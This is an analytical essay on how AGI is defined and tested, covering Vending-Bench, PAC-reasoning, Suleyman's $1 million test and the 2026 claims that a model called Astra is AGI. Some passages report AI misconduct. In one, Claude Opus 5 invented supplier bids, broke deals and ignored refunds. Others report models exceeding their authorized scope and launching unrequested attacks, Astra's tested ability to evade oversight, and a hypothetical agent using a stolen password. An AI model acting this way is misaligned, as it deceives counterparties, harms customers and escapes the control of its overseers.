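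Simulations make it easier to compare models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, with failed deliveries, hostile suppliers and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average of $11,182 in a competitive run of Vending-Bench. It did so partly by inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rival agents and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. Ignoring a complaint lowers the balance only if the designers built in a penalty, so a high balance can mean either that the agent handled the problems or that it learned which ones it could ignore.

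### An expert that checks every step

In *Artificial Expert Intelligence through PAC-reasoning* (2024), Shalev-Shwartz, Shashua and colleagues use nearly the same name as Ban for a different idea. They treat expert intelligence as an alternative goal to AGI rather than a stage on the way to it. They argue that generality is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence, since humanity's greatest achievements often come from people with deep expertise in one field. In their view, reasoning models lack precision.

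Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the same multiplication as the table above, by which an argument of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, is right only about 37% of the time. A logical proof avoids this because each step is guaranteed, but few subjects allow proofs. The researchers propose borrowing a method from science, which is to test each step on examples before relying on it.

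One part of the system, the actor, proposes several versions of the next step, each with a validator, a small program that can tell whether the step's output is right for a given input. Another part, the critic, runs every version on m sample cases and discards any that fails even once. If P is the number of versions, the survivors will all have error rates of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

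m ≥ ln(P ÷ δ) ÷ ε

For example, with ten versions, an error limit of 1% and 95% confidence, the critic needs 530 cases. A version that is wrong more than 1% of the time has less than a 0.5% chance of passing all 530, so the chance that at least one of ten such versions passes is below 5%.

A long chain needs stricter limits. Their theorem requires about 39,600 sample cases to ensure, with 95% confidence, that a whole chain of up to 100 steps is right in 95% of cases. Doubling the number of steps slightly more than doubles the cases, and each case goes through twice as many steps, so the total work roughly quadruples. That is a lot of work, but much better than an error that grows with every step. If no version survives, the system can answer "I don't know".

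The method needs validators and a further check that the steps together answer the question. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that both depend on the subject and will be hard to provide in poorly understood fields. This is the familiar problem that some tasks are hard to check. Nobody knows how to write a validator for a wholesale strategy, for example.

The guarantee also covers only cases like the samples. If the critic draws its 39,600 cases from normal operation of the factory belt, and no widget falls off in any of them, the theorem gives no useful guarantee about what the system will do when one does. PAC-reasoning could therefore produce an expert that is extremely reliable at its usual work but still lacks what Ban calls general function. Reliability and general function are separate improvements on present agents, and a system could have either without the other.

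### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed another name for the intermediate stage, "artificial capable intelligence". Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes a description of it as programs that can set goals and achieve complex tasks with minimal human intervention. To test for it, Suleyman would give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million. The AI would have to find a business opportunity, design a product, find a manufacturer and sell the result online.

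Suleyman's test requires an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (June 2023) reported that he expected AI to pass within two years. He was still waiting in January 2026, the date given in Agarwal's *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (2026). Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes him as calling the test the next big milestone "on our way to AGI". The test now also requires the agent to make the money legally, which seems wise given Opus 5's behaviour in the vending simulation.

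Anyone can check the test's result on a bank statement, but the test measures luck as well as skill. An agent that puts its $100,000 on a fair bet with a one-in-ten chance of winning will have $1 million 10% of the time. *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously*, from Metatrends, a newsletter for entrepreneurs, claims that an agent called Truth Terminal has already shown that the feat is possible. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin. It had no product, manufacturer or business plan, but it promoted a joke cryptocurrency on social media, and the value of its wallet rose to more than $1 million.

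A competent manager, on the other hand, would usually fail, because most well-run shops never multiply their owners' money by ten. Luna could start making a steady profit, which would be a remarkable achievement for an agent, and still be nowhere near Suleyman's target. Repeating the test with many agents and comparing them with human entrepreneurs would remove much of the luck, but it would be expensive. Even then, a pass would show how well an agent does in business, not that it is a distinct kind of AI.

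### One middle or many

Other people describe current systems by how uneven their abilities are. Karpathy popularized the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later used "artificial jagged intelligence". Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here*, combines this jaggedness with what systems accomplish in practice, regardless of how they work internally. He thinks that expert-level but jagged competence across many cognitive tasks has arrived, and that AGI isn't far away.

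Unlike a single level, a jagged profile explains why the agent that proves theorems can also pay the same invoice twice. It also undermines Ban's fourth premise, because gaps with different causes will probably close at different times. But "jagged" describes almost any system, including Deep Blue, which excelled at chess and could do nothing else. The term is little help in forecasting unless someone specifies which tasks a system does well, which it does badly, and how fast the gaps are closing.

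Aguirre distinguishes autonomy (how independently a system acts), generality (the breadth of its tasks) and intelligence (how competent it is at them). He suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", a combination of all three that so far only humans have. By his definitions, a Go program is highly intelligent but very narrow, and the chat models of 2023 were fairly general but did little on their own. An agent that works for hours on a company's software has more autonomy than either.

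If each of the three dimensions could only be high or low, there would be eight combinations, and six of them would lie between a system that is low on everything and AGI. Very different machines could then count as intermediate. A self-driving taxi and a chatbot that knows some law and some medicine both fall between a pocket calculator and AGI, but improving one tells us little about the other. Several combinations therefore seem to describe the middle better than a single stage does, although the dimensions aren't fully independent. An agent that makes too many mistakes can't be left alone for long, so autonomy partly depends on intelligence.

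Aguirre also estimated, for each ability that AI systems lacked in 2024, how likely it was to reach human level through scaling, through adding known techniques, or only through new ones. For learning and memory, he gave scaling 5%, known techniques 80% and new techniques 15%. For world models, he gave 20%, 50% and 30%. On these figures, Ban is probably right that more computing power alone won't close some of the gaps, but closing them may not need a new architecture.

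He concludes that we are "quite on-track" for broadly superhuman AI with existing or known techniques. His numbers support this less firmly than he suggests. His table lists seven abilities under core cognition and under learning and knowledge, and gives each a 5% to 30% chance of needing something new. If these chances were independent, there would be a 37% chance that none of the abilities needs something new. If one discovery would settle all of them, that chance could be as high as 70%. He says the abilities are connected, so the answer is probably between these two figures. The inputs are also one person's guesses from early 2025.

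### What to expect next

The choice between these descriptions matters most when extrapolating a trend. If agents are a distinct kind with a limit of their own, the trend in METR's time horizons could continue for years on tidy tasks without agents ever managing the engineer's month of work, because the trend doesn't measure the ability they lack. The stage could then last until somebody found a new design. If agents are instead a point on a continuum, there is no boundary where we should expect progress to pause, though it could still slow for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power.

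A distinct stage may still be short. Ban himself wrote that someone could build a system with general function within a year or two, perhaps outside the leading companies. His view implies less warning. If general function arrives all at once, rising scores in the years before are little help in predicting when, and an employer or government that waits for a gradual increase will act too late.

One way to tell the two apart is to count how often people have to step in. Andon Labs could record how many times a month Luna's employees have to help it out of trouble, and software companies could do the same for their agents, keeping the jobs and the standard of work fixed as the models change. If the count fell steadily, at different speeds for different kinds of problem, that would favour the continuum. If it stayed flat through several generations of better models and then dropped in nearly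 every job at once, Ban would have been right.

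## Whether the agents of 2026 already count as AGI

Ban thought people would recognize AGI only after it had arrived. In January 2026, an investment firm said that it already had. A group of academics made the same claim in February, as did OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive in September. They used different definitions, or none, so each claim needs its own test.

### What each speaker meant

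Sequoia Capital's *2026: This is AGI* declares that AGI is "here, now" and names coding agents as the first example. Sequoia admits that investors have no authority to propose a technical definition, so it offers a functional one, in which AGI is the ability to figure things out. That definition covers an agent that tries to repair the shop's discount bug, sees a test fail and tries something else, but it also covers a car's navigation system that finds a new route after a missed turn. Testing the claim would require specifying how many kinds of problem a system must figure out and how often it must succeed.

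The February claim that AI already had human-level intelligence came from a comment in the journal *Nature*. Briefly's summary of the comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, lists strong results in mathematics, science, programming and creative writing. It also mentions a test from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The standard comes from Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether a machine could show the flexible, general competence of human thought.

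*Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes the philosopher Edward Feser's reply that such a test can't distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation. He may be right, but none of the three definitions of AGI depends on that difference, and an employer mainly wants to know whether the invoices get paid correctly. A more practical problem is that the listed examples are things language models do well, so they can't reveal what the models do badly.

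In spring 2026, OpenAI president Greg Brockman said of AGI that he was "70 to 80% there", R&D World reported. He expected that within a couple of years there would be an AGI that was still jagged but could do almost any intellectual task people do at a computer. In September, he ended the launch briefing for Astra by welcoming reporters to the AGI era. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he said he thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. He described the goal as a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and said it was a detail whether its memory is in the weights or in written notes.

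Astra doesn't clearly meet the standard he set in the spring. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as a test of business workflows that involve several applications. A system that could manage almost any task at a computer would probably score higher, unless the test is much harder than ordinary office work.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has claimed more than once that AGI has arrived. In March, according to Fortune (2026), the podcaster Lex Fridman offered him an unusual definition of AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and build it up to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AI had already reached this point. He had in mind an agent whose app is briefly popular, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. On an earnings call in late summer, according to TechSpot, he dismissed AGI as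 a senseless milestone and said it had already arrived for certain tasks, a claim that largely drops the requirement that AGI be general. On 6 September, he wrote on X that AGI had arrived with Astra, without defining the term.

Huang had an obvious interest in saying that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and that Huang announced the next 400,000 chips in the same post. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, the birthplace of AGI. Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, adds that Huang had deleted an earlier post that said OpenAI trained Astra on 300,000 chips, three times the figure he gave later. Huang's interest doesn't make him wrong,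 but he gave no argument that readers could check.

OpenAI has less money at stake in declaring AGI than it used to. It pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, and according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, these payments would once have ended when OpenAI reached AGI. A 2023 contract reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate $100 billion in profit. Since April 2026, the payments run until 2030 whatever the technology can do. Tech Trenches finds it telling that the announcement came so soon afterwards, but the new contract removed a financial motive for declaring AGI. The September declaration mainly brought publicity, whereas one before April might have saved OpenAI a great deal of money and started a dispute with Microsoft.

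### The replies

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although Astra's score on the foundation's test was the most impressive result of the launch. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there wasn't enough evidence yet. The foundation had set this standard before Astra's result. When it introduced ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored below 1%, and it said then that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

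In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Finding such things would refute the claim that Astra matches every human ability. It would matter much less under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only by performance on most economically valuable work. Walsh also doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, because the ability is supposed to be general.

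OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney asks which humans it means, at what tasks, and with what tools. She objects to the charter's economic standard because wages, regulation and social choices determine what counts as valuable. For example, childcare counts when a nanny is paid for it but not when a parent does it unpaid. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, since she thinks no definition is stable enough to support that judgement. But if she's right, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, though evidence can still show whether it meets a particular definition.

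Even OpenAI's leaders don't treat AGI as a technical term. A few days before Astra's launch, Altman called it a very poorly defined term at best, and said he had almost called it an "irrelevant marketing term" (quoted more fully in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*). Goldstuck notes in *AI is now superior to humans* that OpenAI's launch page never says Astra is AGI. When reporters pressed Brockman, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". No test result could confirm or refute that AGI in that sense had arrived.

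Other critics doubt the numbers OpenAI published at launch. Live Science reports that a draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, but the published page gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, see the change as a sign of "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test under slightly different conditions to find the highest score. OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six reasoning settings that ARC Prize tested. That would be a mild form of benchmaxxing, and the score rose by only 1.3 points.

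The choice of tests matters more. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave Astra 61 points on its general index at launch, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Four days later it revised the index, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first. The models had not changed, so the ranking depended on the company's choice and weighting of tests.

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, agrees with this criticism but thinks AGI has arrived anyway. In August 2025 it had described four stages of AGI. At the first stage, "competent AGI", a system works effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, carries out connected tasks over several days and notices gaps in its knowledge.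 Forrester finds that Astra now barely meets this description, because it loses what it learns when the session ends and is a poor collaborator.

Writing down the criteria a year in advance was good practice. But a system that works in one domain under close supervision is neither general nor autonomous in the usual sense. Forrester's first stage describes a capable agent, and calling it AGI makes the criteria easy to meet. Forrester also has a commercial interest in the label, because the company sells advice on preparing for the next stage.

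### Astra and the proposed tests of AGI

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared what Astra had demonstrated with the tests researchers have proposed since Turing. The society, a research association with its own conference and journal, starts from the view that no test of AGI is generally accepted. Its list includes Turing's imitation game, intelligence tests designed for people, the coffee test, and Nilsson's Employment Test, which checks whether machines can do people's jobs. It also includes the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain by how they designed it.

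For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It adds that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. These gaps are a reason to doubt that anyone has shown Astra to be general, though they aren't evidence that it falls short. Companies tend to publish the tests on which a new model does well, so a model with uneven abilities could easily have its worst weaknesses in areas that nobody has measured.

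The society also warns against crediting Astra with another model's work. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalized and verified it. Outside mathematicians have yet to examine it. Even if it is correct, it is evidence about OpenAI's systems taken together, which might interest someone looking for a patchwork AGI, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

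One of the most specific tests on the list comes from Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They agreed on ten tasks for a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and they consider success at eight of them strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing a biography without inventing facts, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into formal ones. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and its work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggest progress on at least two of these.

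Three of the ten tasks are much harder, because they require Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries. A system that managed the other seven would still need one of these three to reach eight. Hardly any human could pass, so Forrester has a point when it says that some of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. For the same reason, failing the test would be little evidence against generality, though passing it would be strong evidence for it. Forrester also complains that Marcus helped to write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and then shifted the debate to his ten tasks. But he and Brundage had settled on the tasks before that definition came out, so he didn't invent a new test for Astra.

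### The three definitions applied

The table compares the three definitions with evidence from the best agents of 2026, and from GPT-5 where newer scores are missing.

| Definition | Met | Not met | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Experts rate the best models as good as or better than professionals on most well-specified office tasks | Agents complete only about one in six freelance projects, and those that run shops still need people to rescue them | Most occupations, especially whole jobs that last for months |
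| Breadth: matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Full marks for GPT-5 in mathematics and in reading and writing | Storing long-term memories, where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero | Some of the proposed dimensions on Astra, according to AGI Society |
| Learning efficiency: learns any skill a person can, as efficiently | Unfamiliar games with fixed rules, in fewer moves than people on 96% of levels | The same games at full score with ARC Prize's minimal harness | Open-ended skills that take a person weeks or months to learn |

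Nobody has shown that the agents of 2026 fully meet any of these definitions. They come closest to meeting parts of the third, which is surprising because critics had long considered learning the main weakness of language models. But that definition covers learning "any skill a human can", which includes far more than short games.

OpenAI is partly responsible for the lack of evidence on whether Astra meets the economic definition. Tech Trenches points out that neither the launch announcement nor Astra's system card gave a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of that test. Astra did better than Sol on AutomationBench and at operating a computer, so this one ranking doesn't show that it is worse at office work in general. But it would be odd to declare AGI based on a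 model that may have regressed on the test closest to the charter's wording.

The charter doesn't say whether a system "outperforms" a person if it does the same work at a higher price. Astra costs two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it uses fewer tokens, and Live Science puts it at about 75% more expensive per task on general evaluations. For most office work, a model is probably still cheaper than a person, unless someone has to check and redo its output.

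Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, though it works faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. This is a serious objection for someone who expects AGI to originate ideas, as the early AGI researchers did. Under the charter, his point about speed comes close to supporting the claim that Astra is AGI, because a system that did the same work for an employer in a tenth of the time would outperform people.

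Under the second definition, Astra's score would depend partly on whether written notes count as memory, as Brockman thinks they should. Someone could settle part of that dispute by giving Astra the storage tasks of Hendrycks and colleagues with and without its notes and publishing both scores.

### Whether "autonomous" includes following instructions

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't define the term. It could mean that a system can finish a job without supervision, or that it decides for itself what to do, even when its user has ruled that out. An agent that breaks out of a test environment is highly autonomous in the second sense, but employers wouldn't want to use it.

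After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off carried out an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs. Also in September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

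A model like that would not be AGI under the charter. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to collect an overdue payment, and the agent finds the customer's bank password in an old email, logs in and transfers the money. The invoice is paid, but no one would say the agent had outperformed a bookkeeper, because staying within the owner's instructions and the law is part of the work she pays for. The requirement to stay within them therefore follows from the word "outperform", even if it doesn't follow from "autonomous". An agent that needs somebody to watch for such behaviour isn't autonomous in the first sense either.

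Employees sometimes exceed their authority, so a reasonable standard for an agent is that it does so no more often, and no more harmfully, than a competent person in the same job. Agents work fast, so even a low rate per task may be too high. An agent that oversteps in one task out of 500 and completes 100 tasks a day will overstep about every five days.

The other two definitions don't mention instructions. A model could have all ten human abilities, or learn new skills as fast as a person, and still be too unreliable to release. AGI in either of these senses could therefore exist inside a company before it exists as a product, and outsiders can learn little about how capable a model is from a company's decision to shelve it.

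At Astra's launch, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese told reporters that as models do more on their own, people have to be able to trust them more. Axios reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a serious decline in its ability to monitor Astra, found in tests of whether the model could evade oversight. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang and Pachocki could both be right, because Huang was describing what the model can do and Pachocki was describing how well people can control it.

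### How definitions move the forecasts

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts using a demanding definition, under which a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every occupation whose work is mainly non-physical. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, and the median date for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, was 2047.

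The 2050 date is easy to misread as the year by which AGI is more likely than not. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

or about 40%. This is only approximate, because it multiplies two medians that may come from different people, but it puts the date at which AGI becomes an even bet some years after 2050.

In July 2026, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, gave much earlier dates. They expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker version has to pass a few specific tests, such as convincing a judge in conversation, doing well in a school mathematics exam and playing an old video game. The stronger version also needs the robotic skill to assemble a complicated model car. The forecasts on this one website therefore differ by about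 four years depending on the definition of AGI.

The word "every" in the institute's definition probably matters even more. Suppose there are 200 mainly non-physical occupations, and a system outperforms the best professionals in 190 of them. It clearly meets the charter's standard of most work, at least within this group. By the institute's definition, it isn't AGI until it masters the last ten, which will tend to be the jobs where success is hardest to check or where the necessary records don't exist. AI Futures Project's forecast of an automated coder in 2028 concerns only one occupation, so someone could accept both that date and 2050 without contradiction.

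Definitions explain only part of the difference. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its survey and the July figures from Metaculus also predate Astra.

Another survey, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025, found that 76% of leading researchers thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This doesn't show that AGI is far away, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that, because respondents were asked only whether present methods are sufficient. A researcher who expects somebody to invent a new way of learning in 2028, and AGI to follow in 2030, would also have answered "unlikely".
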